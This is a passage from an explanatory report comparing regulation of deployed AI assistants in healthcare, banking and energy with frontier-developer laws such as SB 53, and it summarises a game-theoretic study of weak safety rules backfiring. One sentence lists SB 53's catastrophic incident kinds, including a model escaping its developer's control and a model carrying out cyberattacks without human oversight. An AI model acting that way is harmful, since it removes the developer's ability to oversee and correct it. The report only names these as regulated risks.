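In Britain, the MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. The device duties therefore fall on whoever gives the model that purpose, often the application builder. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents in Great Britain within 15 days, and sooner in the most serious cases.

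In England, the standard DCB0160 requires a health organisation that introduces a health IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the manufacturer. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they can cover an assistant that falls outside medical device law.

### Banking

US banks have no binding rule specific to language models. The main guidance on the models they use to estimate credit losses or detect fraud is *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011 and covers testing, validation, monitoring and governance, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly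 evolving". Banks face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance.

The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank's assistant uses a language model to propose refunds and ordinary code to refuse any above 500 dollars, the guidance covers neither the model nor the code. A trained classifier that screens the customer's message might count as a model under the guidance, which could then cover the classifier but not the language model it protects.

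The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' use of generative AI is still subject to the general risk management expectations for banks.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November to help examiners assess banks' use of AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI of all kinds.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) recommends judging risk by the harm a failure could cause and how much authority the software has. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

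Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. In one, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. In the other, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Like the April guidance, it sets no enforceable requirements.

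The table compares the framework with two sets of binding rules.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US device law | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding now, if the software is a device | Advice to examiners |
| Logging | Automatic records, kept for at least six months | No specific duty to keep AI traces | Records that support an audit |
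| Human oversight | Required in the design and in use | Clinician review can take software outside the law | Adjusted to the consequences of failure |
| Monitoring | Duties on provider and deployer | Mainly the manufacturer's handling of complaints and reports | Suggested, including for rare events |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | No new duty |

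*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that the group representing these agencies has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model more broadly. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, which can include a language model that writes text. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to important rule-based software. The statement sets expectations rather than detailed legal rules, and it applies only to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. Even so, a large British bank would find it harder than an American one to argue that its refund assistant was outside the guidance.

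### Energy and industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for example by operating pumps, valves and circuit breakers. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

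The agencies advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI access to that network. A water company could then let a model summarise pump readings for an engineer without letting it change the pressure.

None of this is binding, and the rules that are binding mostly concern security. For example, the mandatory reliability standard CIP-008 requires operators of the North American power grid to report certain cyberattacks within an hour. That rule would not apply if a language model misread a sensor and an engineer followed its bad advice, because no attack would have occurred. Other rules might apply if the error caused a power outage.

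### Laws for frontier developers and the failures between

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, not the hospitals that use them. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

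These laws are mainly about catastrophes. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Bad advice from an assistant about lisinopril is not one of the listed kinds. The table shows how several failures could fall outside both these laws and the rules on deployed systems.

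| Failure | Under SB 53 | Under rules for the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores a symptom and one patient is seriously injured | Not a critical safety incident | Reportable if the assistant is a medical device |
| A model update doubles the share of faulty drafts, but nobody is known to be hurt | Not a critical safety incident | The EU provider's monitoring should look for it, but there may be nothing to report |
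| A guardrail appears in the settings but never runs | No specific duty | Depends on the builder's tests and the hospital's checks |
| One weakness in a model injures one patient at each of 60 hospitals | Neither a single incident nor a listed kind | Each hospital sees one case |

The last row is the most worrying because the evidence is scattered. Each hospital could reasonably treat its case as an isolated mistake. If the hospitals bought their assistants from 20 builders, each builder would see about three cases. The model's developer is the only company common to all 60 cases, but neither SB 53 nor US device law requires it to collect reports of ordinary clinical errors from the builders' customers. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which might help, but only if someone tells the developers about the injuries.

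A hospital can close part of the gap through contracts. It could require the builder to pass on reports of faults that may come from the model, and the builder could require the developer to disclose known weaknesses. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

### Could rules on deployers make systems less safe?

If the law puts most duties on deployers and builders, developers may do less about safety themselves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this possibility with a game between a "generalist" company that develops a model and a "specialist" company that adapts it for one use. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example that if restaurants must inspect every ingredient but suppliers have no duties, suppliers may relax their own checks.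 The article reports that the research has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to the final level, β₁.
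5. The companies share the revenue. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The profits are

generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs. Without regulation, the generalist adds δr/2c₀ and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

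In this invented example of how a rule can backfire, r is 2, both costs are 1, and the revenue split is fixed at half each, which leaves out the bargaining in step 2.

| Minimum safety level | Added by generalist | Added by specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
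| 1.2 for the specialist | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the generalist | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 for the generalist, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the specialist must reach 0.9 even if the generalist does nothing, so the generalist stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. The specialist works harder and earns almost nothing, and the product is less safe than without the rule. A minimum of 1.2 does raise safety, but the specialist again does nearly all the work.

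In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company normally spends too little on safety because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the resulting revenue. When the law binds both, each can invest knowing that the other must too. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device.

Laufer calls a rule "weak" if it sets a minimum at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer finds that such rules can backfire in a wide range of settings where the generalist would otherwise have invested something and the specialist would have made a profit. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields.

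The result depends on the assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure, that both companies comply, and that the generalist moves first and can predict the specialist's response. The simple version also assumes that a unit of safety from the specialist can replace a unit from the generalist. The paper contains no data on how real developers have reacted to a law, and Laufer states that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

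The first assumption is the easiest to dispute. A hospital can add an allergy check, but it cannot retrain a rented model that misreads long records. A hospital that needs a better model to meet its legal duty therefore has a reason to demand one. Competition could also discourage developers from cutting their testing. The game has only one generalist, but a hospital's builder can often choose among several models and may leave a developer that tests less. A large developer also sells to many industries, so a rule for hospitals may affect too little of its revenue to change how it trains a general-purpose model.

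Another reason to place duties on builders and deployers is that they know which drugs the assistant handles, which records it can read and whether a pharmacist is on duty. No rule on a robot's developer could specify the safeguards for both the care home and the factory that McDermid and colleagues discuss. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a rule on developers alone could also leave companies unaccountable when they put a sound model to dangerous uses.

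But downstream companies may be unable to meet all such duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring companies that modify a model to test it, write safety cases for it and report incidents to the original developer. It warns that these companies may disable safety features by accident or lack the access they need to make the model safe.

It therefore seems better to place duties on both sides, matched to what each can control. The EU comes closest, with duties on model developers, builders and deployers and written agreements to connect them, though its clause for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses weakens the connection. The three American frontier laws do not fill the same role for a hospital, because the duties they place on developers are meant to prevent catastrophes. A developer could comply with all three and still spend less on making its model detect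 a dry cough.
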